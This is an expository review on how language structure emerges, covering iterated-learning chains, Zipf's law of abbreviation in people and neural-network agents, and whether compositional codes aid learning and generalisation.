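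Kirby and Tamariz simulated a population of ten agents who all started with the same holistic language. At each step, an untrained agent replaced the oldest one, and the oldest remaining agent then spoke 20 times to randomly chosen listeners. Over 2,000 steps, enough to replace the whole population 200 times, degenerate languages took over when γ was 0 and combinatorial ones when γ was 100.

When the speaker was an agent halfway through its life, the change was over ten times faster, and combinatorial languages overtook the original one after about four generations. A younger speaker has heard fewer words, so its prior has more influence on what it says. Kirby and Tamariz conclude that the width of the bottleneck depends on how much people have heard by the time others start learning from them.

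They suggest this could explain a difference between two sign languages of about the same age. Israeli Sign Language has pairs of signs that differ in a single meaningless element, such as handshape, but researchers have found no such pairs in Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language. The Israeli language formed when deaf people from different places came together, often in schools, where children would learn from other learners. The Bedouin language grew up in a village, where older relatives were probably the main models. This remains a hypothesis because nobody has detailed records of who learned from whom.

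### When chains reveal the learners' bias

These results depend on a prior that the modellers chose. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved for any prior that if each learner picks a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chance that a learner late in the chain speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability. In the long run, neither the first language in the chain nor the amount of data each learner hears affects this chance.

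The proof requires several assumptions:

- Every learner has the same prior and applies Bayes' rule.
- Every learner produces utterances in the same way, and learners know what that way is.
- Each learner hears only the previous learner.
- Any language can eventually give way to any other, and the chain does not cycle through languages in a fixed order. Perfect copying would break this condition, because the first language would last for ever.

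Suppose the languages of one generation already follow the prior. The probability that the next learner picks language *i* is then

Σ_d P(*i* | *d*) × Σ_j P(*d* | *j*) P(*j*)

where *j* is the previous speaker's language and *d* is what the learner hears. The second sum is just P(*d*), the overall probability of hearing *d*. By Bayes' rule, P(*i* | *d*) × P(*d*) equals P(*d* | *i*) × P(*i*). Adding this up over everything the learner might hear gives P(*i*), since the probabilities P(*d* | *i*) sum to 1. The next generation therefore follows the prior too. Under the last assumption, this is the only distribution that reproduces itself, and every chain moves towards it. Griffiths and Kalish also give an intuitive reason: the first speaker's words are a single piece of evidence, while the prior acts again in every generation.

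The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable language. A case with two languages, A and B, illustrates how. Suppose learners favour A by 60 to 40 and hear one utterance each. Half of the time, the utterance would be the same in both languages and so tells them nothing. The rest of the time, it points to the speaker's real language with a probability of 95%. For any two languages, Griffiths and Kalish show that

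long-run share of A = P(B→A) / (P(B→A) + P(A→B))

where P(B→A) is the chance that a learner picks A after hearing a speaker of B. For learners who choose in proportion to probability, P(B→A) is 35.9% and P(A→B) is 23.9%, so A's share is 60%, the same as the prior.

Learners who choose the most probable language pick A every time the utterance is uninformative. P(B→A) rises to 52.5%, P(A→B) falls to 2.5%, and A's share reaches 95%. A preference of only 51 to 49 for A gives the same share, because these learners choose the more probable language however small the difference. If 80% of utterances are informative instead of half, A's share is 86%.

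This is why Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths found in 2007 that the strength of a bias made no difference while the bottleneck did. But a strong enough bias does matter in the two-language case, where learners who favour A by more than 95 to 5 choose A even after hearing an utterance that points to B, and everyone ends up speaking A.

We therefore can't tell from the collapse of the 2008 chains how strongly people prefer simple languages. A slight bias was enough if participants chose the most probable language, but the bias had to be strong if they chose languages in proportion to their probability. Griffiths and Kalish note that people often do match their choices to probabilities, but they may not do so when learning words. A prior also doesn't have to be innate or specific to language. Griffiths and Kalish say it can come from limited working memory or knowledge from other areas of life.

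Amplification also affects how learning biases evolve biologically. Kirby describes simulations by Bill Thompson, Kirby and Smith in which agents inherited their bias from parents who had matched the population's language well. Some populations began with no bias and others with a hard constraint, but both ended up speaking almost entirely one type of language, with only a very weak inherited preference for it. Because weak and strong biases led to the same language, natural selection could not favour one over the other, and mutations weakened the hard constraint.

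The convergence proof does not apply to a chain with communication, because the learners are wrong about how speakers produce utterances. In Kirby and Tamariz's model, speakers with γ = 100 avoid ambiguous words, but learners interpret what they hear as if speakers did not. The population can therefore settle on languages that are not the most probable under the prior. Whether the proof's conditions hold is a question for any chain, including one in which developers train a language model on an earlier model's output.

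### Structure without new generations

The 2015 results suggest that new learners are essential for compositional structure. But in 2019, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari found that compositional languages could develop without new generations, among people who kept communicating with one another. Galke and Raviv attribute this kind of result to the need to talk about a growing number of items.

In the 2015 study, the pairs who stayed together communicated about a fixed set of meanings. Kirby and Tamariz explain that a holistic language works for such pairs because their shared history leaves them little need to generalise. New scenes remove this advantage because nobody has a word for them, so the speaker has to invent one and the listener has to understand it at first hearing. Both are then in the same position as a learner in a chain who has to name a picture that was missing from the training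 set.

Reusable parts also save more memory as the number of items grows. For example, a fifth texture in the 2015 experiment would create three new scenes, which would need three new words in a holistic language but only one new ending in a compositional one. In the compositional language, a listener would also recognise the shape from each new word before learning the ending.

A growing set of meanings therefore probably creates much of the same pressure as new learners do. But new learners also have to acquire the old words, so an irregular word can disappear when a learner never hears it. People who stay together can remember their early words and add a system on top of them, so their language might keep more exceptions among its oldest words.

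This interpretation preserves the claim that both pressures are necessary, but only by defining learning as generalisation from limited exposure, by anyone. To keep the claim testable, an experimenter could let the set of meanings grow while teaching everyone a ready-made random word for each new item. If the language still became compositional, having to memorise more words would be enough to explain it, since no one would have needed to name unfamiliar things.

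Structure can also arise without communication when the task prevents people from dropping distinctions. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (Cornish, Dale and colleagues, 2017), people memorised sequences and recalled them one by one, and each person's answers became the next person's training material. The participants did not communicate, but the sequences came to share reusable chunks, like the words and phrases of a language. Because the sequences had no meanings, the experiment could not test whether parts of a message would come to stand for parts of a meaning.

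Kirby reports a closer case, in which hearing people who knew no sign language improvised gestures for 16 animations of a ball, combining four paths, such as a circle, with four manners of moving, such as rolling. Almost all of them showed path and manner at the same time. As new participants learned from recordings of earlier ones, the gestures became more systematic, and in some chains they split into one gesture for the manner followed by another for the path. The starting point may matter, because an improvised gesture resembles what it depicts, which helps learners reconstruct it, while the random labels in the 2008 experiment gave them no such help.

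The form of the meanings also matters. When Carr et al. (2017) used triangles that varied continuously, learning and communication together produced subtler patterns within words, without straightforward compositionality. The neat divisions between shape and texture in the 2015 experiment probably arose partly because the experimenters supplied a grid of three shapes and four textures.

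## Does the cost of producing messages make frequent ones shorter?

The chains and games described so far had no penalty for long words. Real speakers need more effort to produce longer words, and in 1935 the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued that this shapes their vocabulary. He had noticed that frequent words tend to be short, a pattern now called the law of abbreviation. In a large corpus of American English, the most common word is *the*, with three letters, while *administration*, with fourteen, ranks 636th.

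### The law in human languages

Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017) explain Zipf's reasoning in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*. Speakers want to be understood and to save effort. Short words save effort, but there are few of them, since 26 letters allow at most 26 one-letter words and 676 two-letter words. If every meaning had a short word, many meanings would have to share the same word, and listeners would struggle to tell them apart. The best compromise is to use short words for the meanings that come up most often. This can happen without anyone planning it, as when people who mention refrigerators every day start saying *fridge*, while less common things keep their long names.

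The pattern is close to universal. *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length* reports a negative correlation between frequency and length in all 986 languages tested, from 80 families. Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *The optimality of word lengths*, asked how strong it is. Their score keeps a language's word lengths and word frequencies as they are and considers only which length goes with which frequency:

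Ψ = (*L*ᵣ − *L*) / (*L*ᵣ − *L*ₘᵢₙ)

*L* is the actual mean word length, weighted by frequency. *L*ᵣ is the mean expected if the lengths were assigned to words at random, and *L*ₘᵢₙ is the mean if the most frequent word had the shortest length, the second most frequent the next shortest, and so on. A score of 0 means the match between length and frequency is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

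Code 3 from the earlier example has words of 1, 2, 3 and 3 letters, in the best order. *L* and *L*ₘᵢₙ are therefore both 1.75, *L*ᵣ is 2.25 and the score is 1. If people swapped the words for the red circle and the red square, *L* would rise to 2 and the score would fall to 0.5.

Across 20 languages, the average score was 62% or 67%, depending on the texts, with length counted in written characters. In recordings of 46 languages, with length measured in seconds, it was 65%. Speakers get about two thirds of the reduction in length they could get by reassigning their existing words so that the most frequent are the shortest. Entirely new words could shorten messages further. *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,000 languages, which found that they reach only about 30% of the optimum when the comparison is with the shortest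 distinct strings an alphabet allows.

Chinese writing is a rare case in which people deliberately changed the lengths of written forms. Ergen (2026), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation in a Logographic Script*, counted the pen strokes in 11,991 characters. The 100 most frequent average 6.04 strokes, and the 3,991 rarest average 15.53. A mid-twentieth-century reform simplified many characters. Using modern frequencies for both sets, Ergen found that the same score rose from 56% for the old forms to 67% for the new ones. The reform removed about two strokes per character from the thousand most frequent characters and less than one from those beyond rank 3,000.

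### The random-typing objection

A monkey at a typewriter would also obey the law. Suppose it has three keys, *a*, *b* and the space bar, and hits them equally often. Then *a* makes up 1/6 of its words, *ab* 1/18 and *aba* 1/54, because a word with one more letter requires one more lucky keystroke. With *m* letters and a probability *q* of hitting the space bar, the probability of any particular word of *k* letters is

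*q*(1 − *q*)^(*k*−1) / *m*^*k*

as Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, derives. It always shrinks as *k* grows. The monkey has no listener and no wish to save effort, so the law alone cannot prove that people have either.

Petrini and colleagues give two replies to the random-typing argument. First, people do not choose words by hitting letters at random, so random typing is a poor model of how languages arise. Second, random typing produces an efficient code. *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) shows that any code with the lowest possible average length obeys the law of abbreviation, and Petrini and colleagues cite a proof that random typing produces such a code. Its most common words are the shortest strings available, so reassigning words to different strings could not lower the average length.

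The second reply is weaker than the first. Resembling a monkey's output is no evidence against efficiency, but the monkey still produces an efficient code without trying to. Kanwal and colleagues concede that some unidentified statistical process could have made human languages efficient in the same way. To find out whether pressures to save effort and communicate accurately cause the law, an experimenter has to add and remove them.

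### Four conditions

Earlier experiments had shown that descriptions get shorter with repetition. In one, a player began with "upsidedown martini glass in a wire stand" and ended with "martini". But those players could shorten every description without confusing anyone, so Kanwal and colleagues wanted two meanings to compete for one short word.

In the experiment, 124 people recruited online learned names for two plant-like alien objects. One object appeared 24 times and the other 8. Each object appeared with its own long name, *zopekil* or *zopudon*, half of the time and with the shared short name *zop* the other half. Participants then named the objects themselves by choosing between the long and short names, and one object was again three times as common as the other.

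The researchers varied whether participants worked with a partner and whether sending a name took time. Partners had to pick the right object from the name. When sending took time, participants held down the mouse button while the letters appeared one every 1.2 seconds, so *zop* took 3.6 seconds and a long name 8.4. Otherwise, names went through instantly. Pairs whose names took time to send competed for a bonus for being fast and accurate.

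The table shows how often a typical participant used *zop* in the second half of the test. The percentages are converted from the coefficients in Kanwal and colleagues' statistical model.

| Condition | Partner has to understand? | Long names take longer? | *zop* for the common object | *zop* for the rare object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | under 1% | under 1% |
| Time | no | yes | 98% | 98% |
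| Combined | yes | yes | 89% | 13% |
| Neither | no | no | 30% | 10% |

The law appeared reliably only in the combined condition. Using *zop* for the common object and a long name for the rare one averages ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 7 = 4 letters, with no ambiguity. Using long names for both objects is just as clear but takes 7 letters. Using *zop* for both takes 3 letters, but then a partner can do no better than always pick the common object, which is right 75% of the time.

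Some pairs settled on the reverse arrangement, with *zop* for the rare object. This is equally clear but averages 6 letters per message. Which object a player saw first did not explain these cases. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that an early, accidental use of *zop* caught on and that switching later would have risked mistakes.

Repetition alone does not explain the result either. If people shortened whatever they had said many times, both names should have shrunk at the same rate per use, but only the common object's name shrank. Once *zop* meant the common object, the risk of confusion probably kept people from shortening the other object's name.

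The experiment had only two objects and three words, and it recorded what people sent, which may differ from what they thought the objects were called. One player explained that the other object "needed more transmission time", which suggests a temporary shortcut. Such shortcuts can become permanent, as when *omnibus* became *bus*, but this experiment was too short to follow that change.

### Does the law need a listener?

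Even in the condition with neither pressure, participants used *zop* more for the common object (30%) than for the rare one (10%). Kanwal and colleagues suggest that people bring habits of clarity and economy to any language task. Olivier Morin and Alexey Koshevoy propose a mechanism that doesn't require a listener.

In *A cultural evolutionary model for the law of abbreviation*, every word is under the same pressure to become shorter, whatever its frequency. If each use of a word carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently losing a letter, a word used 3,000 times loses three letters on average, while a word used 100 times will probably lose none. Frequent words become shorter because they have more chances to lose letters. The model also predicts a weak correlation between frequency and length, with many words that are both short and rare, as in real languages.

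Morin and Koshevoy add that Zipf's account doesn't explain why long words exist. This objection seems too strong, because short words are limited in number, which gives speakers a reason to keep long ones. A better objection is that many short words are rare, whereas an ideal vocabulary would use those short forms for more common meanings.

*Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* tested the idea in chains of participants who copied sequences of coloured flashes, with no partner and nothing to communicate. The researchers split the sequences into chunks wherever the next colour became hard to predict. More frequent chunks were shorter, but the relationship did not strengthen over the generations. The researchers take this as support for the view that production alone may be enough to make frequent signals shorter. However, the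 random-typing objection may apply, since a long chunk of almost any sequence is less likely to recur than a short one.

The two accounts are compatible. Wear from repeated use could produce a weak form of the law in any behaviour that people copy, and listeners' needs could strengthen it by keeping some words from getting shorter.

### Neural networks that do the opposite

Communicating agents have to be understood, but producing messages takes them no effort. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) gave a sender network one of 1,000 inputs in each round, and a receiver network had to identify it from the sender's message. The most common input came up in 13% of rounds, a thousand times as often as the rarest. Messages could contain up to 30 symbols, including an end marker.

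The networks learned to communicate almost perfectly, but they used the longest messages for the most common inputs, the opposite of what the law of abbreviation predicts. Nearly all the messages were close to the maximum length. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message, weighted by frequency, had 29.4 symbols, compared with 2.29 for the shortest possible code. An earlier survey of human and animal communication found no system that was significantly anti-efficient in this way.

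Galke and Raviv attribute the advantage of longer messages to the number of possible messages, *kⁿ* for *n* symbols from an alphabet of *k*. One of the 40 symbols is the end marker, so *k* is 39. One symbol allows 39 messages and two allow 1,521, already enough for 1,000 inputs. Twenty-nine symbols allow about 10⁴⁶. The sender can choose 1,000 of these that differ from one another in many places, which makes them easier for the receiver to tell apart. Since the sender is not penalized for length, nothing pushes it toward shorter messages.

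To find where the bias came from, Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks before any training. Untrained senders produced messages like a monkey typing at random. With small alphabets, they would have followed the law of abbreviation if they had kept producing distinct random messages. Untrained receivers' responses already differed more between the long messages of trained senders than between messages from random typing, the shortest possible code or real words from human languages. Training therefore moved senders towards messages that receivers could tell apart more easily.

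This result bears on the objection that random typing also makes frequent words shorter. With an alphabet of five symbols, the weighted mean length was 7.6 symbols for random typing and 27.0 for trained networks. The tendency for frequent messages to be shorter can arise by chance and still disappear when two parties have to understand each other, so something in human communication must at least preserve it.

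The number of possible messages explains why length helps, but not why the most common inputs get the longest messages. The reason is probably that training has the most effect on the inputs that appear most often. People in Kanwal and colleagues' accuracy condition also preferred long names when length carried no penalty, but they did so for both the frequent and the rare object.

### A lazy sender and an impatient receiver

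Chaabouni and colleagues then charged the sender for length by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = receiver's error + α × |*m*|

Here |*m*| is the number of symbols in the message and α is the penalty per symbol. The receiver's error is the negative log of the probability it gives the right answer. With α at 0.5, the mean length fell from 29.4 symbols to 7.2 and the law appeared. But fewer training runs succeeded, and the number fell further as α rose. In another setting, with 1,000 symbols, a penalty of 1 brought the code close to the shortest possible, and at higher penalties the networks never learned to communicate.

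A rough calculation shows why α must have a limit. A sender that says nothing still sends the end marker, which adds α to the loss. A receiver that hears nothing and guesses according to frequency has an average surprise of about 5.2, using natural logarithms. A perfect code with 40 symbols has no surprise but adds 2.29 × α. When α exceeds about 4, silence therefore has the lower total loss. Training can fail at a smaller α, because at first the receiver understands nothing and shortening messages is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

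Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, dealt with this by making the price depend on success. They also changed the receiver so that it guesses after every symbol instead of waiting for the end. The name combines "lazy" and "impatient". For an input *i* and a message with *t* + 1 symbols, numbered from 0 to *t*, the loss is

loss = [1/(*t* + 1)] Σₖ error(*i*, guess after symbol *k*) + α(acc) × |*m*|

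α(acc) = acc⁴⁵ / 10

where acc is the share of rounds in which the receiver is right. The first term is the average error over all the guesses, so it rewards a sender that puts the useful information first. The second is the price of length. At 50% accuracy this price is practically zero, at 90% it is 0.0009 per symbol, at 99% it is 0.064 and at 100% it reaches 0.1. The networks can therefore experiment with long messages until they understand each other, and only then have to economise.

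The next table compares the results with English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish (the 1,000 most common words of each) and with the shortest possible code. Rita and colleagues tested which symbols mattered by replacing each one with a random symbol and checking whether the receiver's answer changed.

| Code | Mean length, weighted by frequency | Mean length, unweighted | Symbols that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
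| Ordinary networks | 29.9 | 29.6 | 11% |
| LazImpa | 3.8 | 5.5 | 60% |
| Four human languages | 3.6 | 5.5 | not measured |
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 | 3.0 | 100% |

The ordinary networks' messages contained only 3.3 useful symbols on average, all near the end, and the rest was padding. Their code already followed the law if only the useful symbols are counted. In LazImpa, the useful symbols came first, so the sender could drop most of the padding without losing information.

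Rita and colleagues also tried each change alone. With only the impatient receiver, messages still averaged around 20 symbols, but the most common inputs had the shortest messages. Messages may have stayed long because the first term of the loss is an average, so extra symbols after the receiver has found the answer dilute its early errors. With only the lazy sender, almost nothing changed. The useful symbols were at the end, so shortening messages reduced accuracy, and lower accuracy turned the length penalty off again.

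This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which a length penalty alone was enough to restore the law, probably because the two penalties were scheduled differently. Chaabouni and colleagues kept the penalty in place when accuracy fell, so the networks had to find a shorter code or fail, as some runs did. The scheduled penalty eases when accuracy falls, which lets the networks return to long messages.

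A less direct incentive can also shorten messages. In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) rewarded the sender for choosing each symbol with high confidence, which favours a small vocabulary and an early end marker. The mean length fell from 11.0 symbols, the maximum, to 6.1, while accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. This shows that the original messages were longer than the task required, but not whether frequent meanings had shorter messages.

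### Language models that shorten messages to a partner

Language models are trained on human text, in which frequent words are already short. But when models and people play the same game with a partner, the models make longer labels. Developers also add length penalties to discourage long reasoning texts.

Saujas Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) studied models that handle both images and text. According to the summary in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), such models can develop efficient conventions over repeated rounds of a reference game, provided that they are optimised for both communicative success and low production effort. This matches the combined condition in Kanwal and colleagues' experiment, where neither pressure was enough alone.

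Carmeli and colleagues gave models instructions instead of training them further. A sender and a receiver, both copies of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, saw the same ten images, and the sender had to describe one of them within a length limit. When the sender used ordinary language, the receiver was less accurate with shorter descriptions. For flags, it was right 97% of the time with a limit of 100 words, 94% with five words and 78% with one.

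The researchers then told the sender to invent a concise language for the images. At about ten characters per description, accuracy on flags was 89% with the invented language and 79% with plain language. Each figure comes from 300 rounds, so the ten-point gap is about three times the standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. The invented language also did better on everyday photographs at every length limit.

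These results concern efficiency in general and don't test the law of abbreviation, because each round used a different set of targets and distractors, so the models had no frequent meaning to abbreviate. The messages were shorter in characters but may not have been shorter in tokens, since invented words usually take more tokens than familiar ones. The sender was also told to be concise, so the results show that GPT-4o can economise when instructed to, but not that it would do so on its own.

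An experimenter could test the law of abbreviation itself by repeating Kanwal and colleagues' design with language models. One object would appear three times as often as the other, and the experimenter would vary whether each token is penalized and whether a partner has to understand the message. If the models gave the short name to the common object only when both pressures applied, they would resemble people. If they did so in every condition, they would probably be following habits learned from human text.

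### Does a penalty added by hand explain anything about people?

The penalty in these experiments is the same for every symbol in every message, however often the message is used. Frequent messages become shorter because removing a symbol from a common message reduces the total penalty more than removing one from a rare message. The same would be true for any speaker, human or not, for whom longer messages take more effort. The experiments therefore support Zipf's argument that the effort of producing words makes frequent ones shorter, but they cannot show that people are under this pressure, because the researchers built the preference for short messages into the networks.

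The evidence that speakers avoid effort and that listeners are impatient has to come from people. Speaking and typing take time, and participants in Kanwal and colleagues' study chose names differently when long names took longer to send. Impatience also has some independent support, since listeners are known to anticipate what a speaker will say. Both assumptions are therefore reasonable without any results from trained networks.

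The close match in length, 3.8 symbols for LazImpa against 3.6 for human languages, deserves less weight. Rita and colleagues chose the exponent 45 and the divisor 10, and different values would probably have produced a different average. Neither code is optimal, though the reasons may differ. LazImpa's messages still contain useless symbols at the end, while Ergen suggests that Chinese characters have extra strokes because they use reusable parts, such as the one that marks *river* and *lake* as having to do with water.

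The agents also make it harder to infer a cause from the law of abbreviation alone. Impatience produced the law without any penalty on length, a fixed penalty produced it without impatience, and random typing produces it without either. Networks that only had to be understood gave their most common inputs the longest messages, which is evidence that communicative success is not enough to produce the law. To learn why people shorten common words, an experimenter would have to look beyond the correlation, for example by testing whether a common word stops shrinking when its short form would clash with another word. Zipf's account predicts that it would, but wear from repeated use does not.

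## Is a structured language easier to learn for every kind of learner?

In the 2008 chains, the languages became both more structured and easier to reproduce. The chains can't establish that structure makes a language easier to learn, as many researchers concluded, because the number of words was also shrinking. *What makes a language easy to learn?* (Raviv, de Heer Kloots and Meyer, 2021) also cites a 2012 experiment by Berdicevskis in which languages became more compositional over the generations without becoming easier to reproduce. A direct test has to fix the amount of structure in advance and then measure how well people learn.

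### Teaching people ten languages

Raviv and colleagues used ten miniature languages that groups of people had invented in an earlier experiment while playing a communication game. Each language had labels for 23 scenes, each showing one of four shapes moving from the centre of the screen in some direction. The structure score, a correlation much like TopSim, ranged from 0.07 for the least structured language to 0.84 for the most structured. In a highly structured language, one part of each word gave the shape and another gave the direction. The part for direction could itself be made of smaller parts, such as *o* for up, *i* for right and *oi* for up and to the right. The researchers chose languages with words of similar length, because long words are harder to remember whatever their structure.

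A hundred Dutch-speaking adults took part, ten for each language. They learned 12 of the words, then the other 11, and then practised all 23. In each block they saw every scene with its word for ten seconds, chose a scene for each word and typed the word for each scene, with feedback on their answers. Every word came up nine times in total. They then typed words for the 23 familiar scenes and for 13 new ones.

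Before collecting data, the researchers registered their prediction that people would get more words exactly right in more structured languages. Accuracy instead followed a U-shaped curve. People did best with the most structured languages and worst at a structure score of about 0.36, so a language with some patterns and many exceptions was harder than one with no patterns. Learners may have applied the patterns they noticed to the exceptions.

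Raviv and colleagues also used edit distance to give credit for near misses. Scores on this measure were lowest at a structure level of 0.18, similar for low and medium structure, and again clearly best for high structure. They chose this measure after seeing some of the data, so it is weaker evidence than the registered one. The results of the two measures match for highly structured languages but differ in the middle of the range, which matters because real languages mix rules and exceptions.

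People who learned more structured languages also named new scenes more systematically. An unstructured language has few patterns to extend, so the researchers adjusted each person's generalisation score for the best score anyone achieved in the same language. For example, the best score was 0.5 in a low-structure language and 0.88 in a high-structure one. A raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.82 in the first language but only 0.49 in the second. Structure still had a clear effect after this adjustment. Different people also gave more similar names to the same new scene if their language was more structured, although they had never met. Some learners of the most structured languages did not notice that the scenes were new.

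*Systematic languages are easier to learn* (2025) describes another test, in which 80 English-speaking adults learned languages ranging from fully random to fully systematic. Learners made fewer errors with more systematic languages. They made a language more systematic only when the version they had studied was already highly regular. If this is typical, single learners mostly extend existing regularity, and a chain of learners that starts with random words needs some regularity to arise by chance before structure can grow.

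### The same languages for networks and GPT-3.5

Galke and colleagues tested the same ten languages on machine learners. They trained 100 small recurrent networks on each language, starting from random weights, and followed the human procedure of exposure, guessing and production for 100 rounds. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a prompt without instructions that listed the 23 scenes with their words, then one more scene whose word it had to supply.

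| | People | Small networks | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language knowledge | Dutch and others | none | vast amounts of text |
| Form of each scene | video | six numbers | text |
| Exposure | nine times per word | 100 rounds | whole vocabulary in the prompt |
| Learners per language | 10 | 100 | one model |

People, GPT-3.5 and small neural networks all named new scenes more systematically when the language was more structured. With more structure, their wrong words for familiar scenes were also closer to the right ones. For people and GPT-3.5, this could be because they already knew other compositional languages, but the small networks had no such experience.

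The networks' learning curves show memory and generalisation separately. The next table shows how much a network gained when its language was one standard deviation more structured, which is roughly a quarter of the scale. The values were converted from the coefficients in Galke and colleagues' statistical model.

| | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of familiar words to the correct ones | +0.05 | +0.04 |
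| Generalisation score | +0.02 | +0.14 |

With practice, the advantage shrank a little for familiar words but grew several times larger for new scenes. Early in training, some languages with medium structure were the easiest to learn. One of them used the same marker for all diagonal movement, so networks had fewer different words to learn.

The learners' answers were also more alike when the language was more structured. For one new scene in a language with fairly high structure, a person, a network and GPT-3.5 all produced *fas-huif*. For a new scene in a language with fairly low structure, they produced *gntsoe*, *gntuu* and *gntsii*. All three had learned the beginning that marked the shape, but the language had no clear pattern for the ending.

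Unlike Raviv and colleagues, Galke and colleagues did not adjust the generalisation scores for what each language allows. A learner of a patternless language has nothing to extend, so a low score there is not a sign of poor learning. The results do show that all three kinds of learner find and extend patterns where they exist. People had invented these patterns, so the experiment could not test whether networks learn other kinds of structure equally well.

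### Can agents generalise without compositional codes?

Earlier research on communicating agents had suggested that networks do not need compositional structure. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020), a sender described an object with two to four features, each with between four and 100 possible values, and a receiver had to reconstruct it. The researchers held back a tenth of the combinations for testing, so a pair might train on blue triangles and red circles and then have to communicate about blue circles.

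Pairs of networks handled new combinations almost perfectly as long as there were enough possible combinations. The correlation between the number of possible objects and accuracy on unseen ones was 0.86. The result held when the researchers fixed the number of training examples, so variety mattered, not just the amount of practice. Failures in earlier experiments may therefore have come from giving the networks too few kinds of object.

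To find out whether the successful codes were compositional, Chaabouni and colleagues used TopSim and two measures of their own. One of these, positional disentanglement, checks whether each position in a message is about a single feature:

average over positions of [*I*(symbol; best feature) − *I*(symbol; second-best feature)] / *H*(symbol)

Here *I* is the information, in bits, that the symbol gives about a feature, and *H* is the symbol's entropy. Code 1 from the earlier example scores 1 because its first letter gives only the colour and its second only the shape. Code 2 scores 0.5 because its second letter alone gives no information about either feature. The other new measure counts how often each symbol occurs and ignores its position, so it allows free word order.

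The researchers then tested 141 versions of the game for a correlation between compositionality and accuracy on unseen objects, and found a significant one for at least one measure in only four. The correlation was significant in three versions for TopSim, three for positional disentanglement and one for the third measure. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results per measure. In one version, codes with over 98% accuracy had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

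Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, 90% had more than 80% accuracy on unseen objects. This kind of compositional structure was therefore nearly sufficient for generalisation, but not necessary.

One of the successful codes was partly compositional. Objects had two features with 100 values each, and messages had three symbols. When the researchers scrambled everything but the third symbol, the receiver still got the first feature right 89% of the time. The second symbol alone gave the other feature 68% of the time. The first symbol was useless alone, but together with either of the others it raised accuracy on the matching feature to 100%. It settled cases that the other symbols left ambiguous, much as context settles which kind of *bank* a speaker means.

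Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, went further by writing the languages themselves. The sender had two numbers to communicate, each with 31 possible values. In the compositional language, the message was the two numbers. In the mixed language, it was their difference and their sum, each wrapped around to stay between 0 and 30. For the numbers 5 and 3, the compositional message is 5, 3 and the mixed message is 2, 8. Both languages have the same 961 messages, but a receiver needs both symbols of a mixed message to work out either number.

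The researchers also varied what the receiver had to produce. The table shows how many passes through the training data one type of network needed to learn the code perfectly, and its accuracy on unseen pairs of numbers.

| Required answer | Compositional language | Mixed language |
|---|---|---|
| The two original numbers | 5.3 passes, 97% | 20.1 passes, 8% |
| Their difference and sum | 20.1 passes, 6% | 5.5 passes, 97% |
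| Other arithmetic combinations of them | 30.0 passes, 0% | 26.6 passes, 0% |

When the receiver needs the difference and sum, the mixed language is much easier to learn than the compositional one, and about as easy as the compositional language is when the receiver needs the original numbers. A language is easy to learn when its parts match the parts of the answer. This is consistent with the results with people, since the learners had to name the shapes and directions in the scenes. Researchers therefore have to decide which features the learner needs before they call a code unstructured.

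### Did the measures hide the structure?

Conklin and Smith explained the missing correlation differently. They argued that the emergent codes were compositional but varied, as natural languages do, and that the usual measures wrongly scored this variation as a lack of structure. A code can generalise well despite considerable variation, so on this view Chaabouni and colleagues had found compositional languages without recognising them. Galke and Raviv accept this argument in their review. As an example of what distorts TopSim scores, they give different forms for the same meaning, which they call "homonyms", although the correct term is synonyms.

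Other measures have the same problem as TopSim. On positional disentanglement, the earlier code with two letters for red scores 0.67, and the one that sometimes puts the shape first scores 0.33. The measure based on symbol counts gives the code that sometimes puts the shape first a perfect 1, but it gives the code with two letters for red only 0.6. The code with the three symbols described above also fits the explanation, because most of its structure was regular.

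Hidden structure is probably not the whole answer, though, because the same three measures predicted learning very well in another experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues.

### What happens when a new partner arrives

For this experiment, they took pairs that already handled unseen objects well, kept the sender fixed and trained a new receiver from scratch on its code. They repeated this with three new receivers for each code and with three kinds of network. The table shows the correlations with positional disentanglement in the main version of the game. The other two measures gave almost the same results.

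| New receiver | Speed of learning | Accuracy on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Same design as the original | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Same design, a tenth of the size | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Different design | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The measures must have captured some of the structure of these codes, because they predicted which ones newcomers would learn quickly. A more likely explanation is that the original partners had developed their code together and adjusted to each other's habits, so even an awkward code could work for them, while a newcomer had to learn it from the messages alone.

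Compositional codes have the advantage because the receiver gets more practice with each symbol. With two features of 100 values each, there are 10,000 possible objects, and 9,000 of them appear in training. If one symbol always means red, the receiver sees it with about 90 objects during each pass through the data, and a correction on one red object helps with all of them. If every object has its own unrelated message, the receiver sees each message once per pass, and each correction helps only with that message.

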